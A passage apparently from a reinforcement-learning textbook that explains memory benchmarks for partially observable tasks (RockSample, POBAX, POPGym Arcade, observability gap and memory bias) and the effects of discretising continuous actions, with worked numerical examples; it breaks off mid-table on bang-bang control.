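*Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs* (Smith and Simmons, 2004) introduced RockSample, a rover exploration problem ten times larger than most problems then in the literature. The agent can get a more reliable observation of a rock by moving closer to it, unlike in the Tiger problem, where every sound is equally reliable.

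Tao and colleagues include two versions in POBAX, their suite of partially observable tasks. In the smaller one, a grid of 11 × 11 squares contains 11 rocks, each of which is good or bad. The agent earns 10 for sampling a good rock, loses 10 for sampling a bad one, and earns 10 for leaving the grid on the east side. It can also check any rock from a distance. If d is the distance to the rock and D is the largest distance on the grid, the reading is correct with probability

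½ (1 + 2^(−d/D))

The probability that a reading is correct is 1 if the agent is standing on the rock, 0.89 from five squares away and 0.75 from the opposite corner. Sampling an unchecked rock earns 0 on average. One "good" reading from the opposite corner raises the average to +5, and a second raises the probability that the rock is good to 0.9 and the average to +8. Checking carries no penalty, but it takes a step, so later rewards are delayed and discounted more. The agent must therefore decide whether to check a rock now, check it from closer up, or ignore it.

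RockSample also requires more memory than the Tiger problem. Each of the 11 rocks can be good or bad, which gives 2,048 combinations. Because the rocks are independent, the agent can store one probability per rock instead of one per combination, but it has to update the right rock's probability after every check.

To estimate a ceiling, Tao and colleagues trained an agent with what they call perfect memory. Its observation includes the latest reading from every rock, which is less information than a belief state holds. If the agent checks a rock three times from the opposite corner and the readings are good, good and bad, the rock is good with probability 0.75, because each reading changes the odds by a factor of 3. An agent that used only the latest reading would put the probability at 0.25 and skip a rock worth +5 on average. Tao and colleagues gave their agent a recurrent network, so it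 could in principle have learned to combine the readings. But its score is not a calculated maximum, and an agent with a good belief state might beat it.

### Noise in a long corridor

Noise can also make it harder for an agent to remember earlier information. *AMRL* (Beck, Ciosek and colleagues, 2020) tested this in a T-maze 100 steps long. The environment moves the agent along the corridor automatically, so the agent makes only one decision, at the junction, where it receives a reward of 4 for the correct turn and −3 for the wrong one. This removes exploration as a confound. In the noisy version, every observation includes an extra number that is randomly −1 or +1.

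The extra number is unrelated to the cue, which remains perfectly clear. An ideal agent's belief would go from 0.5 to 1 at the first step and stay there, with or without the noise. The task therefore combines memory length with distraction but doesn't require the agent to accumulate evidence.

Even so, the noise made an LSTM trained with PPO fail completely. Bakker had also filled a corridor with random numbers, but they hardly affected the LSTM in that experiment. Bakker used shorter corridors and a different training algorithm, so the later failure doesn't show that LSTMs in general can't ignore noise.

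Beck and colleagues' own model, AMRL, passes half of the LSTM's output at each step to an aggregator, which combines it with all earlier outputs, regardless of order, by taking an average, sum or maximum. The other half goes straight to the layers that choose the action, so the agent still has information about its current situation.

To compare these options, Beck and colleagues use the signal-to-noise ratio, the squared strength of the stored cue divided by the variance of the noise. In an average over t steps, a cue of strength s contributes s/t. If the noise at each step is independent with variance v, the variance of the average is v/t. The ratio is therefore

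(s/t)² / (v/t) = s² / (tv)

With s = v = 1, the ratio falls to 0.01 after 100 steps. A sum has the same ratio. A maximum can do better, because a stored 5 remains the maximum until a later output exceeds it. The ratio for the maximum has a lower bound that doesn't depend on time.

AMRL also passes the training error back through the aggregator to every earlier step without weakening it. The version that aggregates with a maximum learned the noisy maze quickly. Across Beck and colleagues' T-mazes and similar mazes in Minecraft, their best model improved the average return by 19 per cent over an LSTM with the same number of parameters, and by 9 per cent over a stronger baseline with far more parameters.

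The best way to aggregate observations depends on the kind of noise. In the Tiger problem, if we write each sound as −1 for left or +1 for right, the sum is how many more times the agent has heard the tiger on the right than on the left, which is what it needs to know. From the maximum, the agent could tell only whether it had ever heard the tiger on the right.

To make a T-maze that requires adding up evidence, a designer could make the cue unreliable and show it several times. With three showings at 85 per cent accuracy, an agent that remembers only one of them turns correctly 85 per cent of the time, and an agent that follows the majority does so 94 per cent of the time. With 15 showings at 60 per cent accuracy, the figures are 60 and 79 per cent. The corridor after the last showing could be any length, so the designer could vary noise and memory length separately.

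### Categories of partial observability

Tao and colleagues sort partially observable tasks into eight categories:

| Category | What the agent doesn't know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy state features | the exact values of the state | cart-pole with Gaussian noise |
| Visual occlusion | what is out of sight or too far away | mazes with walls that block the view |
| Object uncertainty and tracking | the condition or location of objects | RockSample |
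| Spatial uncertainty | its own position, or the map | first-person mazes |
| Moment features | positions or velocities | simulated robots with one of the two hidden |
| Unknown opposition | the policies of other agents | multi-agent games |
| Episode nonstationarity | what has changed since the last episode | mazes with a new goal each time |
| Needle in a haystack | a random sequence it has to memorise | Autoencode |

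A task can belong to several categories, and Tao and colleagues don't consider the list complete. POBAX excludes needle-in-a-haystack tasks because they test only memory length, and it leaves the unknown opposition category to multi-agent benchmarks.

The categories describe what is hidden, which doesn't always determine what the agent has to do. Tao and colleagues classify both the T-maze and RockSample as object uncertainty, although the T-maze requires remembering one reliable fact and RockSample requires weighing unreliable observations.

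### Why noise on cart-pole is a poor test

Adding Gaussian noise to the observations is a popular way to make a task partially observable. Tao and colleagues doubt that it is a good test of memory, because agents that see only the latest observation do well on noisy versions of cart-pole and pendulum. This is plausible for mild noise, since the agent gets a new reading at every step and can correct a push in the wrong direction almost immediately. The state also keeps changing, so old readings soon become less useful, whereas in the Tiger problem they stay valid until the agent opens a door.

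Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *POPGym Arcade*, draw a related distinction between weak and strong partial observability. A task is weakly partially observable if an agent can do nearly as well as possible with a few recent observations. Examples include Atari games with stacked frames and simulated robots with hidden velocities. A task is strongly partially observable if the relevant information is spread over the episode, so the agent needs long-term memory.

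Scores from *POPGym* show how noise can affect this distinction. Its "stateless" cart-pole hides the positions of the cart and the pole, and a second version adds Gaussian noise. Each version has three levels, and 1 is a perfect score:

| Agent | No noise: easy | Medium | Hard | Noise: easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.722 | 0.398 | 0.265 | 0.515 | 0.302 | 0.229 |
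| Last four observations | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.856 | 0.449 | 0.326 |
| GRU | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.642 | 0.390 |

The task is weakly partially observable without noise, since four observations are enough in practice. When noise is added, four are no longer enough, and the GRU does better because it can combine more observations.

These scores don't fully support Tao and colleagues' remark, because the agent without memory does badly on the noisy version. But that agent also can't observe the positions, and it does badly at the medium and hard levels even without noise. To test the effect of noise alone, a researcher would have to leave the positions visible.

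The scores suggest another reason to distrust this kind of test. At the hard level, the GRU's lead over the memoryless agent is 0.735 without noise but only 0.161 with it. More noise makes memory more necessary but also limits what memory can achieve, as in the Tiger problem at an accuracy of 0.60. We can calculate the best possible score for the Tiger problem, but the best possible score on noisy cart-pole is unknown, so a GRU that scores 0.390 may be close to it or far below it.

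### Synthetic tasks with adjustable memory demand

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL*, object to two common ways of making memory tasks harder. One is to hide more features, which doesn't account for some features mattering more than others. The other is to enlarge the environment, which changes the underlying decision problem as well as the memory it requires. In both cases, a lower score may have little to do with memory.

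They start instead from what they call the memory demand structure, a set of past steps that predicts the next observation and reward as accurately as the full history does. If an agent has to repeat what it saw four steps ago, the set contains the current step and the one four steps back. Ni and colleagues' memory length would be 5 here, but the set also shows that the three steps in between don't matter.

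Wang and colleagues also measure how much information each step in the set contributes, which depends on what the agent already knows. Suppose a third coin shows heads exactly when two earlier coins match. Seeing only one of the earlier coins doesn't help the agent predict the third, but seeing both determines it. The measure averages over the orders in which the agent could see the two, so each earlier coin is credited with half a bit. This takes a lot of computation, so the measure is mostly limited to synthetic tasks.

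In the simplest of their environments, each observation is a number between 0 and 1. After the first k numbers, each new one is the sum of the previous k with the whole part dropped. With k = 2, 0.3 and 0.5 give 0.8, and then 0.5 and 0.8 give 0.3. At each step, the agent gets a reward of 1 if it correctly predicts which of eight equal intervals the next number will fall in.

An agent that remembers only the last k − 1 numbers can do no better than guess. The missing number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the next number is too. For any k of at least 2, such an agent is right one time in eight, and an agent that remembers all k numbers can always be right. Changing the difficulty parameter k therefore changes neither the score from guessing nor the best possible score, unlike changing the observation accuracy in the Tiger problem.

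With a larger k, the agent has to look further back and store more numbers. It also has to store each number more precisely for the sum to land in the right interval.

Wang and colleagues trained several memory models with PPO and DQN, using ten seeds per setting. Performance fell consistently as k rose. A plain recurrent network matched or slightly beat the LSTM, but when they replaced the sum with a sum of squares, the LSTM did clearly better in at least one setting. The agent has to remember the same steps in both versions, so the ranking of memory models can depend on what the agent must calculate as well as what it must remember.

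In another set of environments, the rule changes, either during the episode or according to the first observation. The second kind hurt performance more. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the agent has to remember the first observation throughout the episode.

One modification to existing tasks delays each reward by k steps. The best policy still depends only on the current state, so the agent gains nothing by remembering old states and has to learn to ignore them. Agents with memory did no better than agents without it.

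The other modification mixes each state with the one before, like an echo:

observation = current state + μ × previous state

With μ = 0.5 and states of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, the observations are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.7, if nothing precedes the first state. The last two observations are the same although the states differ. The agent can recover each state by subtracting half of its estimate of the previous one, which gives 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 and then 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. As with a belief state, the agent combines its last estimate with the new observation.

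Wang and colleagues set μ to 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, which gives 0.5 at k = 1 and 0.875 at k = 3. An error in the agent's estimate is multiplied by μ at each step, so it takes 7 steps to fall below 1 per cent of its original size at k = 1 and 35 steps at k = 3. In a simple task where the agent names the interval that contains the current state, performance fell steadily as k rose.

On cart-pole the decline was weaker. In the version that subtracts the previous state instead of adding it, performance jumped at level 5, where μ is close to 1 and the observation is therefore almost exactly the change from one state to the next. Wang and colleagues suggest that this change is easier to learn from than a partial mixture, because cart-pole's state contains redundant information.

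## Checking that hidden information is what makes a task hard

Designers usually make a task partially observable by hiding something, such as a robot's velocities or the cards already played. Adding memory to an agent can change its score even in a task with nothing to remember, because a memory model also adds layers and parameters and can make training more or less stable. A higher score for an agent with memory is therefore not enough to show that remembering the hidden information helped.

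To find out what caused the difference, a researcher can train both agents again with nothing hidden. Suppose the scores come out like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Partial view | Full view |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without memory | 50 | 75 |
| Agent with memory | 70 | 95 |

The agent with memory leads by 20 points with the partial view and by the same 20 points with the full view, where the latest observation already contains everything that matters. Its lead therefore doesn't come from remembering. If it had scored 75 with the full view, its lead there would be zero, and we could credit its 20-point lead with the partial view to its memory. An experiment with only the partial view can't distinguish these two cases.

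### Recurrent agents that beat the full view

Tao and colleagues tested agents on masked continuous control, a popular set of tasks in which the agent sees either a simulated robot's positions or its velocities, but not both. Using 30 seeds, they compared a recurrent agent that had this partial view with a memoryless agent that had the full state. The recurrent agent did better more often than not, even though the memoryless agent received directly what the recurrent agent had to infer. This happened, for example, on Walker and Ant (a four-legged robot) with velocities hidden.

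Memory can't explain this result, because even a perfect memory could only have recovered the velocities that the other agent already had, and the two would have performed equally well. The recurrent network must have been better at learning to control the robots for some other reason. Tao and colleagues conclude that the type of network matters a great deal in these tasks, and that in most of them agents struggle with something other than missing information.

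### Memory improvability

Tao and colleagues therefore propose a test for environments. An environment is memory improvable if agents with more information about the state do better than agents with less, other things being roughly equal. The simplest version of the test trains the same memoryless agent twice, with two different views:

memory improvability = return with more information − return with less information

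In the invented table, this difference is 75 − 50 = 25, which is how much an agent could gain by recovering the hidden information. If the difference is near zero, the hidden information may not matter much, or something else, such as the learning settings, may be limiting both agents.

It is hard to make the two views differ only in the information they contain. Tao and colleagues use the same general settings, such as network width, for every algorithm on a task, but in two POBAX tasks the views also differ in format. The agent sees Ant or another robot, HalfCheetah, as a single image of 32 × 32 pixels, while the full view is a list of 27 numbers for Ant and 18 for HalfCheetah. An agent given the image has to learn to interpret pixels as well as infer velocities, so some of the difference in score may come from the difficulty of interpreting the image, which memory can't make up for.

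A designer can also make an environment memory improvable by hiding more information. In the survival game Crafter, the agent sees only the nearby part of the map. Tao and colleagues also removed the inventory from the screen, so the agent has to remember what it is carrying. An agent playing the ordinary game, with the inventory visible, serves as the better-informed comparison, although it still sees only part of the map.

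### Two ceilings in Battleship

In POBAX's version of Battleship, the agent fires at squares on a 10 × 10 grid until it has hit every part of four ships. Tao and colleagues use the game to distinguish three views:

- With the least informative view, the agent sees only whether its last shot hit.
- With the perfect-memory view, it sees a grid of all its hits and misses so far.
- With the full-state view, it also sees where the ships are.

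An agent that starts with the least informative view can reconstruct the perfect-memory view by remembering its shots and their results, but not the full-state view, because its past observations don't determine where the ships are. The perfect-memory score is therefore the right upper limit for a test of memory, and the agent usually can't reach the full-state score.

A smaller game shows how far apart the two ceilings can be. Suppose a ship occupies one of four squares, and the agent sees "no hit" until it finds the ship. With the full state, it needs one shot. With perfect memory, it never fires at the same square twice, so it needs 1, 2, 3 or 4 shots with equal probability, which averages 2.5. Without memory, its best strategy is to fire at random, which takes 4 shots on average. Hiding the ship and the past shots therefore adds 3 shots on average, but memory can save only 1.5 of them.

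In POBAX, an agent loses 1 point per shot and earns 100 for sinking the last ship, so its return is 100 minus the number of shots. The ships have lengths 5, 4, 3 and 2, so an agent that knows where they are needs 14 shots and gets a return of 86. An agent that fires at random without repeating a square needs (14/15) × 101, or about 94.3, shots on average and gets an average return of about 5.7.

The perfect-memory ceiling lies between these values. Ships are straight lines, so a hit suggests where the next one might be, but even the best player has to find the ships first. Tao and colleagues estimated this ceiling by simulating a policy that chooses its shots from the belief state. If they had used 86 as the ceiling, even this policy would have seemed to fall short.

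The task requires less memory than it seems to because the environment blocks repeated shots, so agents don't have to remember which squares they have tried. In the four-square game, this rule alone would let a random agent do as well as one with perfect memory. On the full board, memory still helps because an agent can work out likely ship positions from the pattern of hits and misses.

### What the POBAX tests found

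Tao and colleagues tested three PPO-based algorithms on eleven tasks, including a T-maze, RockSample, Battleship, mazes and simulated robots. One algorithm uses a GRU, another uses Transformer-XL, and the third adds a penalty called the λ-discrepancy to the GRU version. The third trains two value estimates that look different distances ahead and penalises disagreement between them, because such disagreement is a sign of hidden state.

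For each task, Tao and colleagues chose the learning settings using a few seeds, then ran the best settings with 30. All three algorithms did better than a memoryless agent with the same view and worse than an agent with more information. The researchers conclude that the gains most likely came from making up for the hidden information. They excluded a third, larger maze because its rewards were too rare and its exploration too difficult for all three algorithms, so it couldn't be used to compare them.

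A score between the floor and the ceiling is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that an agent used its memory. In the invented table, the agent with memory scores 70, between the floor of 50 and the ceiling of 75, but its whole advantage comes from a better network. To rule this out, the researcher also needs that agent's score with the full view.

Tao and colleagues gave the better-informed agent a recurrent network in RockSample and in the versions of Walker and HalfCheetah that hide positions, because the agent learned better with one, even when it had the additional information. This gives a more realistic ceiling, but the gap between floor and ceiling then reflects the network as well as the information. In the invented table, the gap would be 95 − 50 = 45 points, of which the hidden information accounts for only 25.

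### Environment twins

*Investigating Memory in RL with POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents ten small games designed for this kind of comparison. Each game has a fully observable version and a partially observable one. The two versions have the same rules, rewards and actions, and both give the agent an image of the same size. They differ only in what the image shows.

In Navigator, for example, the agent moves a cursor around a grid to reach a treasure without touching any TNT. The full view always shows the treasure and the TNT, while the partial view shows them only at the first step and then only the agent's own position. In CartPole, the partial view hides the cart and the pole after the first step but keeps two arrows that show their velocities.

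A view called "fully observable" here can still hide information from the agent. In Battleship, it shows all past hits and misses but not the ships, so it corresponds to Tao and colleagues' perfect-memory view. Wang and colleagues designed each partial view so that an agent with a perfect memory could reconstruct the full one. In Navigator, the first image shows where the treasure is, so the agent only has to remember it.

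The reconstruction is slightly imperfect in Skittles, where the agent dodges falling blocks. In the partial view, each block has a 50 per cent chance of being visible at each step. A block falls through 11 rows, so the agent sees it at least once with probability 1 − 0.5¹¹, or 99.95 per cent. However, 1 block in 256 stays invisible for its first eight steps, which leaves the agent at most three steps to get out of the way. Even an agent with perfect memory might therefore do a little worse with the partial view.

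Training on both twins doubles the number of runs, so speed matters. According to the project page for *Investigating Memory in RL with POPGym Arcade*, the games run at more than 10 million frames per second on a consumer graphics card, and most experiments finish in under an hour.

### Observability gap and memory bias

Wang and colleagues use the twins to calculate two quantities for each memory model. The observability gap is how much return the agent loses when the environment hides information:

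observability gap = full-view return with memory − partial-view return with memory

Memory bias is how much the full-view return changes when the researcher adds the memory model to the agent:

memory bias = full-view return with memory − full-view return without memory

Combining the two definitions gives

partial-view return with memory = full-view return without memory + memory bias − observability gap

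The invented agent has a gap of 95 − 70 = 25 and a bias of 95 − 75 = 20, and 75 + 20 − 25 = 70. Its partial-view score alone isn't enough to separate the gap from the bias.

Memory improvability and the observability gap are easy to confuse. In these examples, both are the difference in score between the two views, but memory improvability is measured for an agent without memory and the observability gap for an agent with memory. If memory recovers all the hidden information, the observability gap falls to zero while memory improvability stays the same. In the invented table both are 25, so the agent's memory has recovered none of the hidden information.

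Wang and colleagues used PQN, a simplified relative of DQN that doesn't store past experience, to train a memoryless agent and seven memory models, using five seeds. With the full view, some memory models did much worse than the memoryless agent, even though the network included a connection that let the agent bypass its memory. They had suspected that the memory models' additional parameters would raise scores. They also found negative memory biases with PPO and DQN, so the problem isn't specific to PQN.

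### Four patterns in one model's scores

The LRU, the linear recurrent unit from the parity experiments, did relatively well in these games. The table compares its scores in four of them with the memoryless agent's. The highest scores are close to 1.

| Game | LRU, full view | LRU, partial view | Observability gap | No memory, full view | No memory, partial view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Easy | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.88 | −0.20 |
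| CartPole Easy | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Autoencode Easy | 0.26 | 0.27 | −0.01 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Battleship Hard | 0.47 | 0.60 | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.07 |

In Navigator, the LRU plays well when it can see the treasure, so the game is hard because the treasure is hidden. Hiding it lowers the LRU's score by 0.47, compared with 1.08 without memory, so memory helps a great deal. Five people averaged 0.94 whether the treasure was visible or hidden, so the partial view contains enough information to play well, and the remaining loss comes from the LRU.

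In CartPole, hiding the positions doesn't lower the LRU's score, either because the positions don't matter or because the LRU has recovered them. The memoryless agent's score falls from 0.99 to 0.86, so the positions do matter, but memory can add only about 0.13 at this level. The hard level is a much better test because hiding the positions there lowers the memoryless agent's score from 0.95 to 0.31, but the LRU's only from 0.97 to 0.95.

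Autoencode also has a gap of about zero, but for a different reason. The agent has to repeat the cards in reverse order, and in the full view they stay on the screen. The LRU does equally badly with either view, so something other than hidden information makes the task hard for it. Its score is close to 0.25, the score an agent would get by guessing among four suits.

The people who played Autoencode averaged 0.79 with the cards on the screen and 0.28 without them, so the game could test memory in an agent that had learned to play the full version. Until an agent has learned that, we can tell little about its memory from the difference between its scores on the two versions. The same is true of Tetris, where the partial view hides blocks once they have landed. The memoryless agent scores −0.23 at the easy level with either view, so it hasn't learned to use the landed blocks even when they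 are visible.

In Battleship Hard, the LRU scores 0.13 higher with the partial view than with the full view. This difference is about 3.5 standard errors across five seeds, so it is unlikely to be chance. An agent with the full view could ignore the extra markers and play exactly as it would with the partial view, so its best possible score is at least as high. A clearly negative gap therefore shows that training fell short of the best policy with the full view.

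### How memory bias can reverse a ranking

Memory bias can change which memory model seems to handle hidden information best, as it does on CartPole Hard. TTT (test-time training) stores its memory in weights that it keeps updating during an episode, and MinGRU is a simplified GRU.

| Memory model | Full view | Partial view | Memory bias | Observability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.64 |
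| LRU | 0.97 | 0.95 | +0.02 | 0.02 |
| Transformer | 0.92 | 0.71 | −0.03 | 0.21 |
| TTT | 0.63 | 0.59 | −0.32 | 0.04 |
| MinGRU | 0.88 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.34 |

With the partial view, the transformer scores 0.71 and TTT scores 0.59, but these scores alone don't show that the transformer has the better memory. TTT plays badly even when it can see everything, and hiding the positions lowers its score by only 0.04, compared with 0.21 for the transformer. TTT is therefore better at making up for the hidden positions, while the transformer is better at learning to balance the pole. The difference between the two drops is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is probably real, though five seeds are few.

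The transformer is a better choice than TTT for balancing a pole with hidden positions because it scores higher. Judging which memory works better also requires looking at the gap.

The gap can't be the only measure, because an agent that never learns to play can score equally badly with either view. In Navigator Hard, for example, the transformer scores −0.49 with both views, so its gap is zero. TTT's small gap in CartPole Hard is more meaningful because its partial-view score of 0.59 is well above the memoryless agent's 0.31.

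Subtracting scores also assumes that whatever lowers TTT's full-view score lowers its partial-view score by the same amount. Better learning settings might raise its full-view score to 0.95 but its partial-view score only to 0.75, which would make its gap about the same as the transformer's. Wang and colleagues chose one group of settings for all their PQN agents after testing the memoryless agent, MinGRU, the LRU and a linear transformer. They didn't include TTT or the ordinary transformer in that search, so unsuitable settings may account for part of these two models' negative bias.

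Tao and colleagues' results support this explanation. When they chose settings separately for each kind of agent, recurrent networks did better than memoryless ones on several tasks, even with additional information. Tao and colleagues also suggest that differences in tuning explain why memory didn't seem to help in *POPGym*'s version of Battleship. Memory bias therefore depends on both the memory model and how it is trained.

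### When the twins need different policies

The observability gap measures every difficulty that hidden information causes, not just the need to remember. In Navigator, an agent with perfect memory could move exactly the same way with either view. In other games, hiding information changes what the agent should do.

The Tiger problem is an extreme case. An agent that could see the tiger would open the other door at every step and earn 10 each time. When the agent has to listen to locate the tiger, even the best policy earns only about 1.08 per step, so the gap between the two versions would be about 8.9 per step even for an agent with a perfect memory. An agent that listens forever earns −1 per step, which is 11 less than the full-view agent, and memory can recover only about 2.1 of those 11 points.

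A fully observable twin of the Active T-Maze would show the cue all the time, so the agent would have no reason to visit the oracle. If an agent solved this twin but failed the original, we would know that hiding the cue made the maze hard, but not whether the agent failed to remember the cue or never learned to look for it.

The Passive T-Maze is better suited to comparing a full-view version with a hidden-cue version, because the agent always walks past the cue and takes the same route whether or not the cue stays visible. For mazes like the Active T-Maze, a designer could add a third version that shows the cue at the first step and then hides it. Comparing this version with the full-view version would measure how hard it is to remember the cue, and comparing it with the original would measure how hard it is to go and find the cue.

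### When the full view is harder to learn from

Like the LRU, MinGRU did better with the partial view of Battleship Hard, scoring 0.45 against 0.42 with the full view, though this difference is small enough to be chance. The LRU also did better with the partial view of Count Recall Hard, a card-counting game, where it scored 0.23 against 0.15 with the full view.

The full view of Count Recall displays every card so far, so the agent has to learn to count symbols in a crowded image. With the partial view, it sees one new card at a time and can keep a running count. Keeping that count may be easier for a recurrent network to learn, even though the full view contains more useful information. Similarly, the full view in Battleship fills up with markers, while the partial view shows only the one under the cursor. Wang and colleagues also found that irrelevant past observations affect recurrent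 agents' value estimates, which could do more harm when those observations are more varied.

People, however, scored higher with the full view. They averaged 0.57 with the full view of Count Recall Hard and 0.14 with the partial view, and in Battleship Hard they averaged 0.88 and 0.32. The full view is therefore easier for a player who can already read the screen. A trained agent's full-view score is thus only an estimate of the ceiling. In Battleship Hard, the LRU scored 0.60 with the partial view, which is higher than either it or the memoryless agent scored with the full view, so neither full-view score can be the true ceiling.

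A full view can also be incomplete. NoisyPole adds Gaussian noise to CartPole's positions and velocities. At the hard level, the memoryless agent scores 0.70 with the full view and 0.66 with the partial one, while the LRU scores 0.97 with either. Memory therefore helps considerably, since the LRU scores 0.31 more than the memoryless agent with the partial view. Judged only by the 0.04 difference between the memoryless agent's scores, the game would seem barely memory improvable.

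By the definition above, the LRU has a memory bias of +0.27 in this game, which we would normally attribute to its network rather than its memory. But its bias is only +0.02 in CartPole Hard without the noise, so its network has little advantage in balancing a pole. If the noise affects what the agent sees, the LRU is more likely averaging out the noise over several frames. It would then be using its memory even with the full view, and subtracting the memory bias would remove the benefit the researcher wanted to measure.

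## Discrete and continuous actions

Most tasks described so far give the agent a short list of actions, such as left and right. A robot's motor instead accepts any value in a range, which designers usually scale to between −1 and 1. Action discretisation replaces this range with a finite list, such as −1, 0 and 1.

Replacing a continuous range of actions with a list changes several things at once. The agent loses precision because it can't choose values between the list's entries. A longer list restores precision but gives the agent more actions to try and evaluate. The agent also explores differently, since choosing randomly between only two values, −1 and 1, pushes a motor much harder than choosing randomly from the whole range. Researchers often switch algorithms at the same time, for example from SAC to DQN, which needs a list. If the score changes, any of these differences could be the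 reason.

### How much precision the agent loses

A one-step task isolates the loss of precision caused by discrete actions. The agent sees a target x, drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, and chooses an action a. Its reward is −(a − x)². With continuous actions, it can choose a = x and get the maximum reward of 0.

Now divide the range into K equal bins and let the agent choose only the centre of a bin. Each bin is 2/K wide, so if the agent picks the bin that contains the target, its error e is uniformly distributed between −1/K and 1/K. The expected loss is the average of e² over that interval:

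(K/2) × ∫ e² de = (K/2) × 2/(3K³) = 1/(3K²)

Doubling the number of bins therefore reduces the loss to a quarter.

Many researchers place the actions differently. *Discretizing Continuous Action Space for On-Policy Optimization* (Tang and Agrawal, 2019) uses K evenly spaced values that include −1 and 1. The gap between neighbours is then 2/(K − 1), and the same calculation gives an expected loss of 1/(3(K − 1)²).

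| Number of actions K | Loss with bin centres | Loss with the end points included |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.037 | 0.083 |
| 11 | 0.0028 | 0.0033 |

An agent that ignores the target and always answers 0 also loses 0.333 on average. An agent that sees the target perfectly can do no better if its only actions are −1 and 1. If its two actions were −0.5 and 0.5, it would lose only 0.083. Precision therefore depends on where the actions lie as well as how many there are, and a designer should state both. Including the end points reduces precision in this task but helps in tasks where the agent needs full power.

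### Several dimensions at once

A robot usually has several motors, and each adds a dimension to the action. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, K choices in each of d dimensions give Kᵈ joint actions. With 11 choices in each of 6 dimensions, an ordinary DQN needs 11⁶ = 1,771,561 outputs, one for each joint action.

If the network handles each dimension alone, it needs only 6 × 11 = 66 outputs. Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Continuous Control via Q-learning*, built an agent of this kind, DecQN (decoupled Q-network). It estimates the value of a joint action as the average of one number per dimension:

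Q(s, a) = (Q₁(s, a₁) + … + Q_d(s, a_d)) / d

The agent can maximise this average by picking the best entry in each dimension separately. Each Qᵢ still takes the whole state s as input, so the output for one leg depends on the positions of the other legs.

DecQN learned to control a simulated dog with 38 action dimensions. With three choices per dimension, it needed 114 outputs, while an ordinary DQN would have needed about 1.4 × 10¹⁸. In Seyde and colleagues' experiments, the two agents performed about equally well on tasks with few dimensions, but DQN ran out of memory on the larger ones.

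An agent trained with PPO can also choose a value for each action dimension independently, whether the actions are discretised or continuous. The usual continuous policy is Gaussian. The network outputs the centre of a bell curve for each dimension, and the agent draws a value from each curve independently.

### What separate outputs cannot represent

Suppose an agent has two arms and moves each one left or right. It gets a reward of 1 if both move the same way and 0 otherwise.

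| | Second arm left | Second arm right |
|---|---|---|
| First arm left | 1 | 0 |
| First arm right | 0 | 1 |

DecQN can't represent this table. Its estimates for left–left and right–right add up to (Q₁(left) + Q₁(right) + Q₂(left) + Q₂(right))/2, and its estimates for the two mismatched pairs have the same sum. But the true values add up to 2 for the matching pairs and 0 for the mismatched pairs. If the agent tries all four pairs equally often, the estimates with the smallest squared error are 0.5 for every pair, which doesn't distinguish matches from mismatches. An ordinary DQN has four outputs and can learn all four values.

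DecQN can still learn to match if it doesn't try all four pairs equally often. If it mostly moves both arms left and rarely changes more than one arm at a time, it mainly tries three of the pairs, and it can fit their values of 1, 0 and 0 exactly. This fit gives right–right a value of −1 instead of the correct 1, but the agent already earns the maximum with left–left.

Seyde and colleagues observed this in a two-step game for two players. DecQN couldn't learn the correct values when all of the agent's actions were random, but when half were random, it learned accurate values around the best policy and solved the game.

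A harder game gives each player three choices and penalizes certain mismatches. When the penalty was large, DecQN couldn't reliably solve the one-step version. It did solve a 1,000-step version in which one player accelerates a point along the x-axis, the other accelerates it along the y-axis, and both see its velocity. The players can use the current velocity to coordinate. Controlling a robot is more like this second version, since the state usually shows which movement is already under way. DecQN's success on robots therefore doesn't show that it can solve one-step coordination problems.

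Separate outputs can represent the value exactly when it is a sum with one term per dimension. For example, DecQN could represent the values exactly if the target task had six targets and six actions, with a loss for each.

A policy with separate outputs chooses each arm's move independently. If the first arm moves left with probability p and the second with probability q, they match with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). This is 1 when both always move left, so the policy can play the game perfectly. However, it can't choose left–left half the time and right–right the other half, because setting p and q to ½ produces a mismatch half the time.

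This seldom matters in reinforcement learning, because either matching pair is as good as a mixture of both, but it can matter a great deal in imitation learning, where the demonstrations may contain both. In *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?*, Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) trained robot controllers to imitate demonstrations, using 512 bins per action dimension. By the formula above, rounding to 512 bin centres produces an expected squared error of only about 0.000001. Yet when the network chose every entry of an action sequence independently, in one pass, it succeeded in only 27.1 per cent of trials on RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks.

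The same bins worked much better when the network refined the sequence over several passes, which lets each entry adapt to the others. Success rose to 53.9 per cent, against 52.7 per cent for a continuous version that also used several passes. Guidance, a technique that sharpens the network's action probabilities, raised the one-pass score to 49.2 per cent. Precision can't explain these gains because the bins never changed. Yi and colleagues attribute the low original one-pass score to the network choosing entries independently and ending up with incompatible ones, as in the arm game.

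They also conclude that one-pass discrete controllers consistently beat one-pass continuous ones. On RoboCasa this result depends on guidance, since the continuous one-pass controller scored 38.8 per cent without it. They didn't apply guidance to the continuous controller because it outputs a single answer, with no distribution to sharpen.

### When two actions are enough

In some tasks the best control is always full power in one direction or the other, which engineers call bang-bang control. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) explains when it arises using Pontryagin's maximum principle, a result from control theory.

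Suppose a push changes the state in proportion to its strength. Let b be the future reward that each unit of push adds at a given moment, which is negative if the push does harm. The best action a is then the value between −1 and 1 that maximises

b × a − cost(a)

Without a cost, this is a straight line in a, so its maximum is at one end of the range. Three kinds of cost lead to three kinds of control:

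| Cost of an action | Best action | At b = 0.6 | At b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 if b is positive, −1 if it is negative | 1 | 1 |
| Fuel: the size of a | 0 if b is between −1 and 1, otherwise as above | 0 | 1 |
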